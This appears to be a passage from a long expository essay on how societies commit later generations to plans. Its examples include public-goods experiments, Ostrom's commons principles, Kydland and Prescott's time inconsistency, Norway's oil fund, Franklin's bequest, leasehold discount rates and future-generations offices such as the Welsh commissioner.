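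Most real voters choose representatives instead of deciding directly, and representatives can do worse. Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016), in *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, divided groups of 18 people into six "countries" of three. Each country's representative contributed on its behalf to a shared climate fund. If the fund missed its target, everyone had a 90% chance of losing their remaining money. After the first of three games, the representatives voters re-elected had contributed less than those they voted out. Over the three games, groups with representatives contributed less, relative to their target, than groups of six people who each decided for themselves.

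Elections can't be the only cause, because the gap was already there in the first game, when the researchers picked the representatives at random. Acting for others may itself make people bargain harder. Hamman, Weber and Woon found in *An Experimental Investigation of Electoral Delegation and the Provision of Public Goods* that groups tended to elect public-spirited leaders, and replaced those who didn't make everyone contribute in full. The results may differ because a leader of the whole group can make everyone better off, while a representative of one country can help its voters by leaving the cost to the other five. Neither experiment involved later generations, but a government that leaves costs to its successors is in much the same position as a representative who leaves them to other countries, except that its successors can't bargain.

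### What a ten-minute game can show

The main result of the 2014 experiment is fairly secure. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated it along with 20 other prominent studies in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (2018). Eight of the 21 failed to replicate, but FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this one as a success in its entry *Cooperating with the future*.

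It is less clear how far the result applies to real sacrifices. Each task took about ten minutes, and a player who took 10 units instead of 20 gave up 50 cents. Lohse and Waichman saw almost the same collapse under free choice when the stakes were higher and a fair contribution was €5. But they didn't test whether voting still works at those stakes, let alone when it means paying a higher tax for 30 years. The players also knew the rules exactly and could see that one generation taking too much would leave nothing for later ones.

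The games are more useful for comparing rules than for measuring generosity. They show that a binding vote can stop a minority from overruling a majority that wants to conserve, but not whether a given town has such a majority.

Outside the laboratory, Hauser and colleagues found that, among 128 countries, the more democratic ones scored higher on an index of sustainable energy. The correlation held when they controlled for income, inequality and corruption, but they call it preliminary. The index also counts secure and affordable energy, which benefits people now. Democracies have not solved climate change, and judging from the games, one reason may be that no vote binds every country. This resembles the experiment in which two of the five players could take as much as they liked.

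### Cows on a Swiss alp

Some communities have shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without ruining them. These common-pool resources are hard to fence off, and each user depletes them. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will destroy it unless they privatise it or submit to outside control. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected counterexamples in *Governing the Commons* (1990).

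The anthropologist Robert Netting studied Törbel, a village of about 600 people in the Swiss canton of Valais. Families owned their gardens, vineyards and hay meadows privately, but shared the forests and the high summer pasture, or alp. In 1483 the residents signed a document setting up an association to regulate the shared land. Outsiders who bought property in the village gained no right to use the forests or the alp.

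Under a rule from 1517, no one may send more cows to the alp than they can feed through the winter. A family with enough hay for five cows can graze only five, so it can't buy extra animals in spring, fatten them on the shared grass and sell them in autumn. The rule is easy to enforce because officials count the cows as they go up. An official who catches someone breaking it can keep half the fine.

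At the end of the summer, the villagers divide the cheese according to how many cows each family sent. Families also help maintain the alp, mostly in proportion to their cows, by clearing paths and rebuilding huts after avalanches. Officials mark the trees that people may fell and assign them by lot. The members meet every year to discuss the rules and elect the officials.

The winter rule fits the pasture only roughly, since it limits the herd to what the hay meadows can feed rather than what the alp can support. If farmers doubled their hay with fertiliser, the rule would allow twice as many cows. The annual meeting could then change the rule, which may be one reason the association has lasted.

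### Eight principles, and how well they predict success

Ostrom looked for what Törbel had in common with other long-lived cases, including Japanese mountain villages and Spanish irrigation systems. She found eight design principles:

1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and people who take more also contribute more.
3. Most of the people who live under the rules can help to change them.
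4. Those who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and grow with the seriousness of the offence.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
7. Governments let the users make their own rules.
8. If the resource belongs to a larger system, there are organisations at several levels, each dealing with problems of its own scale.

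Ostrom also checked whether fragile and failed cases, including Turkish fisheries and Sri Lankan irrigation projects, had followed the same principles. None of the clear failures met more than three. However, she had few cases and had worked out the principles from some of them.

In 2010 Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor Tomás tested the principles against 91 later studies. They judged the principles well supported, but split three of them in two. For instance, they separated the boundary of the resource from the boundary of the group, because a community can have one without the other. In 2016 Jacopo Baggio and colleagues compared combinations of principles across 69 fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Rules that suited local conditions, and a fair balance between what people took and what they contributed, were important to success everywhere. The importance of other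 principles depended on the resource, with clear membership mattering more for mobile resources such as fish and monitoring mattering more for stationary ones such as trees.

These reviews show that the principles tend to accompany success, but not that they predict it. In most of the underlying studies, researchers already knew how a case had turned out when they described its rules. Success may also produce some of the principles, since a thriving fishery can afford guards and gives fishers less to quarrel about. A better test would record the rules of several hundred communities today and check the condition of their resources in 30 years.

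### For descendants or for themselves?

The eight principles describe how living users keep one another from taking too much, without mentioning the future. The groups of three in Montpellier failed to prevent such overuse.

Limiting the herd on the alp soon benefits the villagers who do it. Suppose 60 families share a pasture that is already full. One more cow gives its owner cheese worth 100 francs, but leaves less grass for the other cows and reduces the value of their cheese by 150 francs. If the families share this loss equally, the owner loses 2.50 francs and comes out 97.50 ahead, while the village as a whole is 50 francs worse off that same summer. The villagers would therefore have good reason to limit the herd even if they were selfish and had no children.

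Ostrom thought descendants mattered too. In the long-lived cases she studied, people expected their children and grandchildren to inherit their land, so a family could benefit from work even if its results came slowly. She contrasted local fishers, who hope their grandchildren will fish the same waters, with trawler crews, who can move on. On this account, the villagers conserved for their own families rather than for future people in general, which fits the rule that kept outsiders off the alp.

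In an experiment reported in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021), players given a 50% chance of inheriting the resource themselves left more for the next generation than players with no such stake. The effect disappeared when the researchers played recordings of people chatting. Because the players stood to benefit themselves, the result is evidence of self-interest rather than concern for one's children.

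Commons like Törbel's could also have arisen through adaptation. In the computer model of *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), simulated people who limit their harvests can survive competition from people who don't, and even displace them, if their groups manage a shared resource and defend its boundaries. The anthropologists Eric Alden Smith and Mark Wishnie argued in 2000 that a practice should count as conservation only if people designed it to prevent damage. By that standard, they concluded, voluntary conservation is rare in small-scale societies, although sustainable use is common.

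Törbel passes their test, since its residents wrote down rules to protect the alp and fined people who broke them. But the rules don't show how far ahead the residents were looking. Forest rules should be better evidence than pasture rules, because a tree high in the Alps can take more than a century to mature, so whoever spares a sapling will never fell it. But the motives for protecting forests are also mixed. In 1397 the people around Andermatt, in another Swiss valley, banned cutting in the forest above the village, which also protected their own houses from avalanches. A rule that made villagers plant trees for timber they could never use would be clearer evidence, as would records showing that families without heirs supported the restrictions as firmly as everyone else.

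## How can one generation commit the next to a plan?

A village that spares its oak saplings depends on every later generation to spare them too. Greed can ruin such a plan, but it can also fail when later generations are sensible and want the same things as its makers. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce today but will no longer be the best one to follow when the time comes to carry it out.

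### Houses on a flood plain

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to live on a certain flood plain. It announces that it will not build levees there. But if people build houses anyway, protecting them will be worth the cost. People can work this out, so they build the houses, and the army's engineers then build the levees.

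Suppose 100 households could each gain $20,000 by building on cheap land beside the river, but each would expect $50,000 of flood damage without a levee. If they believed there would be no levee, none would build. But once 100 houses are standing, a $3 million levee prevents $5 million of damage, so a sensible government builds it. The households foresee this, so they build and gain $2 million between them, while taxpayers spend $3 million. Nobody has made a mistake, but the town ends up $1 million worse off than if the flood plain had stayed empty.

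Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause. In their simplest model, which has two periods, people's behaviour in the first period, x₁, depends partly on the policy they expect in the second, π₂. A government that could fix π₂ in advance would consider how it affects x₁. If the government instead chooses π₂ in the second period, it takes x₁ as given, because people have already decided whether to build the houses. The two approaches lead to the same policy only if expectations about π₂ don't affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ don't matter to society.

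Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, patients would gain if any firm could copy it. But if inventors expected the government to allow this, they would invest less in new drugs.

A government's promise not to help flood victims is hard to believe. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* points out that the public has seen earlier governments rescue flood victims and so doubts new promises. A government with many rivers might let the first town flood to discourage building near the others, but ministers who expect to leave office soon gain little from a reputation for keeping such promises. A law against building on the flood plain is more reliable, because it prevents the houses that would later give the government a reason to help.

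### Making it slow to change course

Kydland and Prescott recommend rules that are simple enough for anyone to notice when a policymaker breaks them, and that are slow to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggest that Congress could set rules for money, taxes and spending that take effect only after a two-year delay.

Some constitutions also impose a delay. Sweden's parliament has to pass a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between. The delay helps if temptations are brief but good reasons for changing a plan persist. Suppose each of eight successive councils has a 20% chance of being tempted to drop a plan that is still worth keeping. If one council can drop it alone, the plan has a 0.8⁸, or 17%, chance of surviving all eight. If two councils in a row must agree, its chance is 78%. But a plan that has become useless also lasts one council longer.

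That calculation assumes that each council's temptation is independent of the previous one's. A 40-year housing shortage would tempt several councils in a row, so the second vote would add little protection.

### Handing the decision to someone else

A government can also delegate a decision to people who have less reason to give in. Central banks are the best-known case. In Kydland and Prescott's model, unemployment depends on whether inflation is higher than people expected:

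u = u* − λ(π − πᵉ).

Here u* is the normal rate of unemployment, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is how much unemployment falls for each percentage point of unexpected inflation. Suppose u* is 5% and λ is 0.5. If everyone expects prices to stay level, a government that creates 4% inflation can cut unemployment to 3%. But people who know the government is tempted to do this will expect 4% inflation and set wages accordingly. The country then has 4% inflation, and unemployment stays at 5%.

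An independent central bank with orders to keep inflation low has less reason to attempt surprise inflation. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, with no clear difference in growth or unemployment. That is roughly what the model predicts. However, a public that strongly dislikes inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish politicians who let prices rise, so some of the correlation probably reflects public opinion.

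Delegation also lasts only as long as politicians tolerate it. Between 2019 and 2021 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed three central bank governors, and annual inflation passed 80% in 2022. Few other countries had inflation close to that high, even though energy prices were rising everywhere.

Central banks are a limited model for plans that span generations. A central bank can succeed by keeping inflation low over the next few years, and the public can see fairly soon whether it has. Nobody can check so quickly whether an agency is looking after the interests of people in 2150.

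### Norway's oil money

Norway uses a fund and a spending rule to share its oil wealth with later generations. The state puts its net income from oil and gas into the Government Pension Fund Global, and each year withdraws enough to cover the deficit in the rest of its budget. Despite its name, the fund pays for public spending in general. Under a guideline from 2001, withdrawals should on average match the fund's expected return after inflation. If that estimate is right, Norway can spend the return forever without reducing the fund's real value.

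The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *Fiscal policy in 2026* shows that the government originally estimated the fund's expected return at 4% and lowered the estimate to 3% starting with the 2018 budget. If the fund earned 3% a year and the state withdrew 4%, the fund would lose about 40% of its real value in 50 years. Norway kept the principle of spending only the return but revised the estimate when its expectations changed.

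So far governments have mostly stayed within the limit. The Norwegian Government's *The Revised National Budget* puts withdrawals at 2.6% of the fund in 2025 and projects 2.7% for 2026. The fund earned about 15% in 2025, according to European Pensions' *GPFG would be up to NOK 600bn smaller without active management*.

That growth allows politicians to spend much more without breaking the rule. The IMF (2025) reports that the fund grew from about 400% of mainland GDP, which excludes oil and gas, in 2023 to about 490% in 2024, so 3% of the fund rose from 12% to 14.7% of mainland GDP. Planned withdrawals in 2026 equal 12.6% of the mainland economy's trend output, so public services already depend heavily on the fund. If the fund lost a third of its value, the same withdrawals would be about 4% of what was left. The government would have to make painful cuts or exceed the limit, at least for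 a while.

Blöchliger, writing for the OECD, describes a debate in Norway about adding a rule to limit spending directly. The IMF thinks that the present rule has served the country well, but that changing the 3% figure alone would not fix the rule's weaknesses.

The rule is a weaker commitment device (an arrangement that makes a decision hard to abandon) than it looks, because an ordinary parliamentary majority could drop it. It has probably lasted partly because it's simple enough for voters and journalists to see when a budget exceeds 3%. But it has been in place for only 25 years, during which the fund grew enormously. A long fall in share prices would test Norway's commitment much better.

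### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin tried to commit two cities to a plan lasting 200 years. In 1789 he added an amendment to his will that left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia. Managers in each city were to lend the money at 5% interest to married craftsmen under 25 who had completed an apprenticeship. After 100 years, each city was to spend £100,000 on public works and go on lending the rest for another century. Each city and its state would then divide what was left.

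Franklin had worked out the sums. At 5% a year, money grows about 131-fold in a century, so £1,000 becomes £131,000. The £31,000 left after spending on public works would grow 131-fold over the next century, to £4,061,000.

The loans soon dwindled. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *The Franklin Foundation vs. Attorney General & others* (1960) records that less than 6% of Boston's fund was on loan to craftsmen by 1836, and that the managers made no such loans after 1886. There were fewer apprentices, and applicants struggled to find people to guarantee their debts. The managers put the idle money into other investments, mostly with an insurance company. By 1894 Boston's original $4,444 had grown to about $431,000, or roughly 4.5% a year.

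Franklin had also relied on an office that didn't last. He named Boston's selectmen, who ran the town, and three church ministers as managers, but Boston replaced its selectmen when it became a city in 1822. Swett, in *Guide to the Franklin Fund records*, explains that the aldermen then served as managers until a court ruled in 1903 that they had no authority to do so. Meanwhile, the city treasurer held the $329,000 set aside for public works in 1894. It eventually paid for a technical school, which opened in 1908.

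In 1958 the Massachusetts legislature voted to end the trust early and give the remaining money to the school, provided that the court agreed. The school's supporters argued that the trust had lost its purpose because nobody could make the loans any more. The court refused, replying that Franklin had also wanted to give money to later generations and that this was still possible. The fund did find new borrowers, lending to more than 7,000 medical students between 1960 and 1990, according to Mental Floss.

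*Franklin invents $6.5 million squabble* (Butterfield, 1990) reported that Boston had $4.5 million by 1990 and Philadelphia had $2 million. The historian Whitfield Bell attributed the gap to wiser investment in Boston. *Benjamin Franklin's legacy of virtue* (Yenawine, 1995) compares the $6.5 million total with the $36 million Franklin had forecast. The roughly $102,000 left in Boston's fund in 1894 grew about 44-fold by 1990, but prices rose about fifteenfold, so its buying power only about tripled.

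Franklin had left the final use open, "not presuming to carry my views farther", and people in both cities argued about it. Philadelphia's mayor first planned to spend the city's share, about $520,000, on a concert featuring the singer Aretha Franklin. After public criticism, he appointed a panel, which proposed grants for school leavers learning a trade. Nealon (1993) reported a ruling that Boston's share belonged to the city and the state, not the technical school. According to a note later added to a copy of that report, the legislature then passed a law giving the money to the school.

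Franklin's commitment worked much better for the money than for the loans. Managers in any century can leave money invested, and a court can easily check whether they have. Lending to young craftsmen required apprentices and guarantors, which no court could order Boston to supply. The bequest still needed judges willing to protect Franklin's wishes from the legislature.

### Paying for the year 2125

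Franklin's bequest is unusual, but ordinary property buyers also pay for ownership more than a century away. Many homes in Britain and Singapore are sold as leaseholds, which give the buyer the property for a fixed period, often between 99 and 999 years. Others are sold as freeholds, which the buyer owns permanently. If two homes are otherwise identical, the difference in price shows how much buyers value owning the home after the lease runs out.

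Suppose a home's rent starts at D a year and grows at a rate g, and buyers discount future rent at a rate r. The freehold is worth D/(r − g). A lease of T years is worth

D/(r − g) × (1 − e^(−(r−g)T)).

The share of the freehold's value that lies beyond T years is therefore e^(−(r−g)T). If r − g is 1.9% and T is 100, the share is e^(−1.9), or about 15%.

In *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2014) estimated the actual price differences from home sales records in both countries, adjusting for size, location and other features. The table compares their estimates with the formula's.

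| Years left on the lease | How much cheaper than a freehold | Formula, r − g = 1.9% | Formula, r − g = 5.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10–15% | 15% | 0.3% |
| 125–150 | 5–8% | 6–9% | Under 0.1% |
| Over 700 | No difference | 0% | 0% |

A rate of 1.9% fits the prices well, but Giglio and colleagues call it unrealistic as a constant rate. They put the average return on housing at 6.5% or more and rent growth at about 0.7%, which makes r − g at least 5.8%. At that rate, buyers should hardly care what happens after a century. The most likely explanation is that buyers apply a high discount rate to rent in the next few decades and a much lower one to later rent. Giglio and colleagues conclude that the discount rate for rent more than 100 years away is below 2.6%.

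The homes with shorter leases rented for about the same as similar freeholds, which suggests that they weren't worse homes. Buyers paid as much for very long leases as for freeholds, so they don't seem to dislike leases as such either. Bracke, Pinchbeck and Wyatt (2017), in *The Time Value of Housing*, also found low long-term rates in London sales from 1987 to 1992, before leaseholders had their present right to an extension. Fear of a costly negotiation to extend a short lease may therefore not explain the low rates.

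In *Dynamics of the Long Term Housing Yield*, Bäcker-Peral, Hazell and Mian (2024) made a cleaner comparison by measuring how much the price of the same flat rose when its owner extended the lease. Using more than 130,000 extensions, they found that the long-term housing yield (r − g) fell from 5.3% in the early 2000s to 2.8% in 2023. If those yields applied at every horizon, the share of a home's value that comes from more than 100 years ahead would have risen from 0.5% to 6%. So buyers seem to give the distant future some weight, but how much seems to change over time.

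A distant benefit can be valuable today even if these buyers don't care about anyone alive in 2125. Someone who plans to sell in ten years wants a good price, which depends on what the next buyer expects to get from the one after. This works only if buyers trust later courts to respect the lease, so the market depends on governments keeping a long commitment.

### Do markets plan further ahead than governments?

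The Adam Smith Institute's *We already have a Department for the Future* argues that markets already plan for the long term, and that a government department for the future would be a mistake. Politicians look no further than the next election, it says, while oil and mining companies regularly make 50-year investments. A company's value is the present value of all its future income, so its share price should fall if managers sacrifice later profits for quick ones. The Institute thinks families may plan even further ahead, because people now often meet their great-grandchildren, so it wants to abolish inheritance tax.

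The leasehold evidence supports part of this argument. Prices can reward someone for preserving an asset whose benefits will arrive after their death, since a landowner who plants oaks can sell the forest when it is half-grown. Elections rarely offer a similar reward for projects such as sea walls, because a minister can't sell the credit for one that is half-finished.

People not yet born can't bid in today's markets, and prices leave out harm to things that nobody owns. A mine's share price reflects the ore it will produce over 50 years, but it reflects the cost of poisoned water 80 years from now only if investors expect the company to still exist and a court to make it pay. A family that saves for its own great-grandchildren may also be content to leave such damage to other people's great-grandchildren.

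Foresight in markets can even make time inconsistency worse, because private investors can plan well for themselves by expecting the public to rescue them. The households on the flood plain built there because they correctly predicted what the government would do. If they sold their houses, the price would include the value of a levee that the government had promised never to build.

### Oaks for warships

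Sweden's navy also planned more than a century ahead. Sweden had lost the oak forests of Swedish Pomerania after the Napoleonic Wars, so in the 1830s the crown began planting oaks for warships on the island of Visingsö. There were about 300,000 by mid-century. According to *Visingsö’s Oak Forest*, the chief of the navy learned in 1975 that the first trees were ready. The navy turned them down because it no longer built warships from oak.

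This was long-term planning, since none of the planters could have expected to see the ships. The plan succeeded except that its forecast was wrong. The crown had committed its successors to a material rather than to the country's goal of a navy that could defend it.

The mistake cost fairly little because oaks have other uses, and most of the work was over once the trees were growing. Other navies planted oaks for future ships too. The International Oak Society notes that one of these plantations, France's forest of Bercé, later supplied beams for the new spire of Notre-Dame. If Sweden had instead committed itself to keeping a shipyard full of carpenters ready for 140 years, it would have had to pay for the shipyard every year.

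### Deciding in advance when to think again

The Netherlands plans for rising seas but leaves some decisions for later. Its Delta Programme grew out of a commission's advice in 2008 and has had its own law since 2012. The law provides a dedicated fund and requires the government to report to parliament every year. Planners review the main strategies every six years, and a group of experts watches for signals, such as faster sea-level rise, that would justify changing them sooner.

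A good signal has to come early enough to act on. Suppose a storm barrier can cope with 50 centimetres of sea-level rise, a replacement takes 20 years to build, and the sea might rise by as much as a centimetre a year during construction. The town then needs to start work when the sea has risen 30 centimetres. If the sea rises by 3 millimetres a year until then, work starts in a century, and the town can spend its money on something else in the meantime. Today's engineers don't have to guess the date, because the town will reach the signal sooner if the rise speeds up.

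A signal doesn't force anyone to act, though. A government that dislikes the cost can dispute the measurements or order another study, and a noisy record may make it hard to tell for years whether the sea is rising faster. The Delta Programme is too young to show whether Dutch governments would act on a signal when the response is very expensive. The fund helps, because a council that already has the money has less reason to delay.

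How tightly a plan should bind successors depends partly on whether people will act on what they expect those successors to do. Kydland and Prescott's case for rules rests on such expectations. If builders and investors think a later council might lift a ban on building on the flood plain, they will buy land there and lobby for the change. The ban therefore needs to be much harder to change than the height of the town's sea wall. Expectations don't affect the sea, so the town loses nothing by leaving the wall's height to later engineers, who will know more.

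Money also needs firm protection, because each council is tempted to skip maintenance even when nobody's expectations are at stake. The town could require every council to pay into a wall fund and let engineers decide how to spend it. The fund's stated purpose would also have to be broad enough to allow for surprises. A fund to "keep the lower town safe from the sea" would let engineers replace the wall with a barrier or a wider beach, while a fund to "maintain the wall" might leave them repairing stonework that no longer protects anyone.

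## Do offices and laws for future generations change decisions?

A council that skips a payment into its wall fund probably won't lose the next election over it, because the wall will hold for years and few voters read the accounts. Politicians know this. In 1981, David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, was asked how he would fix Social Security's long-term funding. He reportedly saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010" (Caney, *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*).

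Several countries have created offices to look after future generations. These offices have produced many reports and recommendations, but there is much less evidence that they have changed decisions.

### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with votes in 3,141 American counties in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties and for nationwide swings. The president's party did better where the government spent more on disaster relief. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person won the party about 0.8 percentage points, and an extra vote cost roughly $27,000. Spending on preparation, such as flood protection and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on votes.

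Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that spending 1% more on disaster preparation, about $6.7 million over two election cycles, prevented about $49 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7 for every dollar spent. Counting later years, they put the savings at about $15 per dollar. These estimates are rough. Their standard error implies a 95% range of about $1.60 to $13 for the $7 figure, and the next project would probably save less than the average one, because governments tend to start with the most urgent. Even so, the government was spending about 16 times as much on relief as on preparation.

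Simple short-sightedness doesn't explain the pattern well. If voters remembered only the last few months, spending just before an election would have won more votes than earlier spending, but it didn't. Relief won votes only when the money went directly to individuals, not when it paid for collective work such as clearing debris. Nearly all preparation is collective, so it is hard to tell whether voters dislike preparing for disasters or just like direct payments.

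Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 Americans in 2021 and found that 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also said how likely they were to re-elect imaginary governors. Spending more on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief, even though respondents read that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. In real referendums, voters also approved nine of the 11 measures on disaster preparation that Gilens and colleagues found (82%), compared with 75% for similar referendums in general.

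Both studies could be right if voters like prevention but rarely hear about it. People in the survey learned what each governor had spent, but levee repairs seldom make the news. Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one.

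Interest in prevention can fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named flood protection as their top concern. The two questions weren't identical, but the different wording can hardly explain the whole drop.

An office that keeps drawing attention to neglected dangers might therefore help. But a levee also protects the people who pay for it, so neither study shows whether voters would reward a sacrifice for people living in 2150.

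### What such offices can do

In *Institutions for Future Generations*, the philosopher Tyler John lists 33 proposals. One of the strongest would let a minority of legislators stall or veto a bill they judged to be in contempt of future generations, unless the courts overruled them. Bruce Tonn, whose surveys found that people struggle to imagine life 20 years ahead, proposed a weaker institution called the Court of Generations. The US Supreme Court and one citizen from each state would judge whether the country was intolerably endangering its descendants, but they couldn't order anyone to do anything.

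Governments have mostly chosen weak versions. All four bodies in the table could give advice, and none could veto a law.

| Body | Could it demand information? | Could it delay a decision? | Could it go to court? | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commission for Future Generations (2001) | Yes | In effect, by asking for time to study a bill | No | Lapsed in 2006 |
| Hungary's Parliamentary Commissioner for Future Generations (2008) | Yes, and investigate complaints | It could ask for the suspension of harmful decisions | Yes | Replaced by a deputy with less independence |
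| Finland's Committee for the Future (1993) | It can hear experts and commission studies | No | No | Still active |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner (2016) | Yes, during a formal review | No | The Act gives no specific power | Still active |

Israel's commission worked inside parliament. Its head, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could ask for time to write an opinion on a bill, which gave him some bargaining power when the government was in a hurry. When his term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor. Members had complained about the commission's cost and its interference in their work.

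Hungary's first commissioner for future generations, the environmental lawyer Sándor Fülöp, investigated complaints from the public and could take part in court cases. Caney recounts that the Fidesz party, which came to power in 2010, passed a law in 2011 abolishing the post. A general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights took over, with a deputy responsible for future generations. The deputy can't take a law to the Constitutional Court and has to persuade the commissioner to do it.

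Finland's Committee for the Future consists of 17 members of parliament. They respond to a report on long-term issues that each government must produce, and they study subjects such as new technology, but they don't normally handle bills. Other politicians may tolerate the committee partly because its members are colleagues rather than outside critics.

Perhaps parliaments abolish bodies that get in their way and keep those that don't, but there are too few cases to tell. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission is an exception: it was mainly an adviser, yet the government closed it in 2011, after 11 years. An ordinary parliamentary majority can abolish any of these offices, so they are unlikely to protect later generations from a government determined to ignore them.

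### When a court can strike down a law

A constitutional clause is harder to remove than an office. According to *Institutions for Future Generations*, to protect later generations, such a clause must override ordinary laws, be harder to amend than those laws, and have an independent body to enforce it.

Hungary's constitution obliges the state to preserve natural resources, including water, for future generations. In 2018 the country's president referred a bill that would have let people drill wells without a permit to the Constitutional Court, which relied on this duty to block it. The rule changed a decision even though the government had already weakened the office meant to defend future generations. The protection is less secure than it looks, because Fidesz wrote the constitution with a two-thirds majority that could also amend it.

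In 2021, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the emissions cutting until after 2030, which would restrict young people's freedom later in life. Within months, parliament moved the target for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. The ruling was probably a major cause, although the European Union was also tightening its targets and a German election was approaching. Later governments still have to meet the new target. The court relied largely on the rights of people already alive, so the case gives less support to the idea that people not yet born have rights of their own.

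### A Welsh motorway

The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 requires public bodies to set objectives that serve seven goals for Wales and to consider the long-term effects of what they do. A commissioner advises them and monitors their progress. People often credit the Act with stopping a motorway.

The M4 narrows at a pair of tunnels in Newport, where traffic regularly queues. In 2014 the Welsh Government chose a relief road south of the city, the black route, that would have crossed the protected wetlands of the Gwent Levels. The Act's duties took effect in 2016, and a public inquiry into the road opened the next year. Ministers argued that the road complied with the Act. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, replied that they had misread it by trading some of its seven goals against others, when it required them to pursue them all.

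The inspector who ran the inquiry recommended building the road, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled it in June 2019. He said that the government couldn't commit to the cost, and that he would have refused on environmental grounds even if the money had been available.

Howe's campaign may have led Drakeford to give more weight to the wetlands, but it is hard to show that the Act was decisive. The cost alone would have stopped the road. Older laws already protected the wetlands, and the government had declared a climate emergency a few weeks earlier. Drakeford had also recently replaced a first minister who was more sympathetic to the road.

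The road is under discussion again. The Plaid Cymru government elected in 2026 has ruled out the black route but announced an 18-month study of road improvements. The study could lead to a new motorway, according to a BBC report quoted in *In search of the least best solution* (Ames, 2026). Ames also notes that the previous review left out tolls and road charging because the government wasn't pursuing them. Labour, which cancelled the road, now wants one. *Welsh Labour criticised over calls for M4 relief road after axing plans* (Groves, 2026) reports that the party proposed a motion in the Welsh parliament, the Senedd, on 21 October calling for work to begin.

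The present commissioner, Derek Walker, had urged the government not to "take Wales backwards", as Price (2026) reports in *Future Generations Commissioner issues warning to Welsh Government over M4 plans*. He can object again, but the Act gives him no power to stop the study or the road. So even if the Act helped block the motorway, it has not bound later governments to that decision.

### What the commissioner can require

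The commissioner's strongest power is to review a public body under Section 20 of the Act. During a review, he can require the body to supply information unless another law forbids it. He then publishes recommendations, which the body must take all reasonable steps to follow unless it is satisfied that there is a good reason not to, or it chooses another course of action. Public bodies, including ministers, can therefore reject a recommendation they disagree with, but they must publish their reasons.

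Walker announced a Section 20 review of energy policy in July 2026, according to Business News Wales' *Wales Must Act Now on Energy for People and Planet* (2026). He says in Marine Energy Wales' *Future Generations Commissioner for Wales announces review into energy policy and decision-making* that Wales is not on course to meet its renewable energy targets. He planned to consult people over the summer and choose the review's exact focus in October, so it is too early to judge the results. The review can make ministers explain their energy policy in public, but it can't make them approve a wind farm or change a budget.

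Public bodies have a duty to follow the commissioner's recommendations only when they come from a Section 20 review. They have no equivalent duty to act on the general report that the commissioner must publish every five years. The 2025 report contained 50 recommendations. *Cymru Can* (2026), a briefing by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, reports that 50 public bodies have responded, adopting 22% of the recommendations and accepting another 30%. They accepted many of the remaining recommendations "in principle".

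### Has the Welsh Act worked?

According to the briefing, the number of public bodies accredited for paying a "real living wage", which is meant to cover the cost of living, has risen by 38% since the 2025 report. All 13 public services boards, which are local partnerships, are now working on climate risk assessments, up from half. The commissioner may have contributed to these changes, but the briefing doesn't compare them with changes among employers or councils he didn't advise. The wage recommendation also mainly benefits people working today. The Act covers present needs as well as future ones, so the recommendation is within its remit, but it is poor evidence that anyone is making sacrifices for later generations.

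Outside assessments are less favourable. In 2025 Wales's public auditors found that the Act was "not driving the system-wide change that was intended", the BBC reported in *Wales facing unrecognisable future, warns commissioner*. They found good examples, but also public bodies that had given the Act little or no explicit thought, particularly in the health system. In a report the same year, the commissioner found strong support for the Act among public servants, but said public bodies did not always use the objectives they had set under it. A Senedd committee concluded in 2026 that the law was fundamentally important and needed strengthening. Plaid Cymru has promised a review.

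In 2016 the legal scholar Haydn Davies questioned whether courts would be able to enforce the Act's broad duties. Campaigners later tried to use the Act to stop a school closure in Neath Port Talbot, but a High Court judge refused to let the challenge go ahead, describing the duty as general and aspirational.

The official measures of well-being don't show whether the Act worked either. The 2025 figures showed improvements in volunteering and some environmental measures, but poverty persisted and healthy life expectancy fell. A pandemic and budgets set in London also affected these figures. Researchers could learn more by comparing similar decisions, such as those on roads or flood defences, in Wales and in parts of England before and after 2016.

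### Speaking for the people of 2060

Researchers in Japan have tried changing how people discuss a decision without creating a permanent office. In Future Design, a research programme founded by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo, some people in a meeting are asked to speak for those not yet born.

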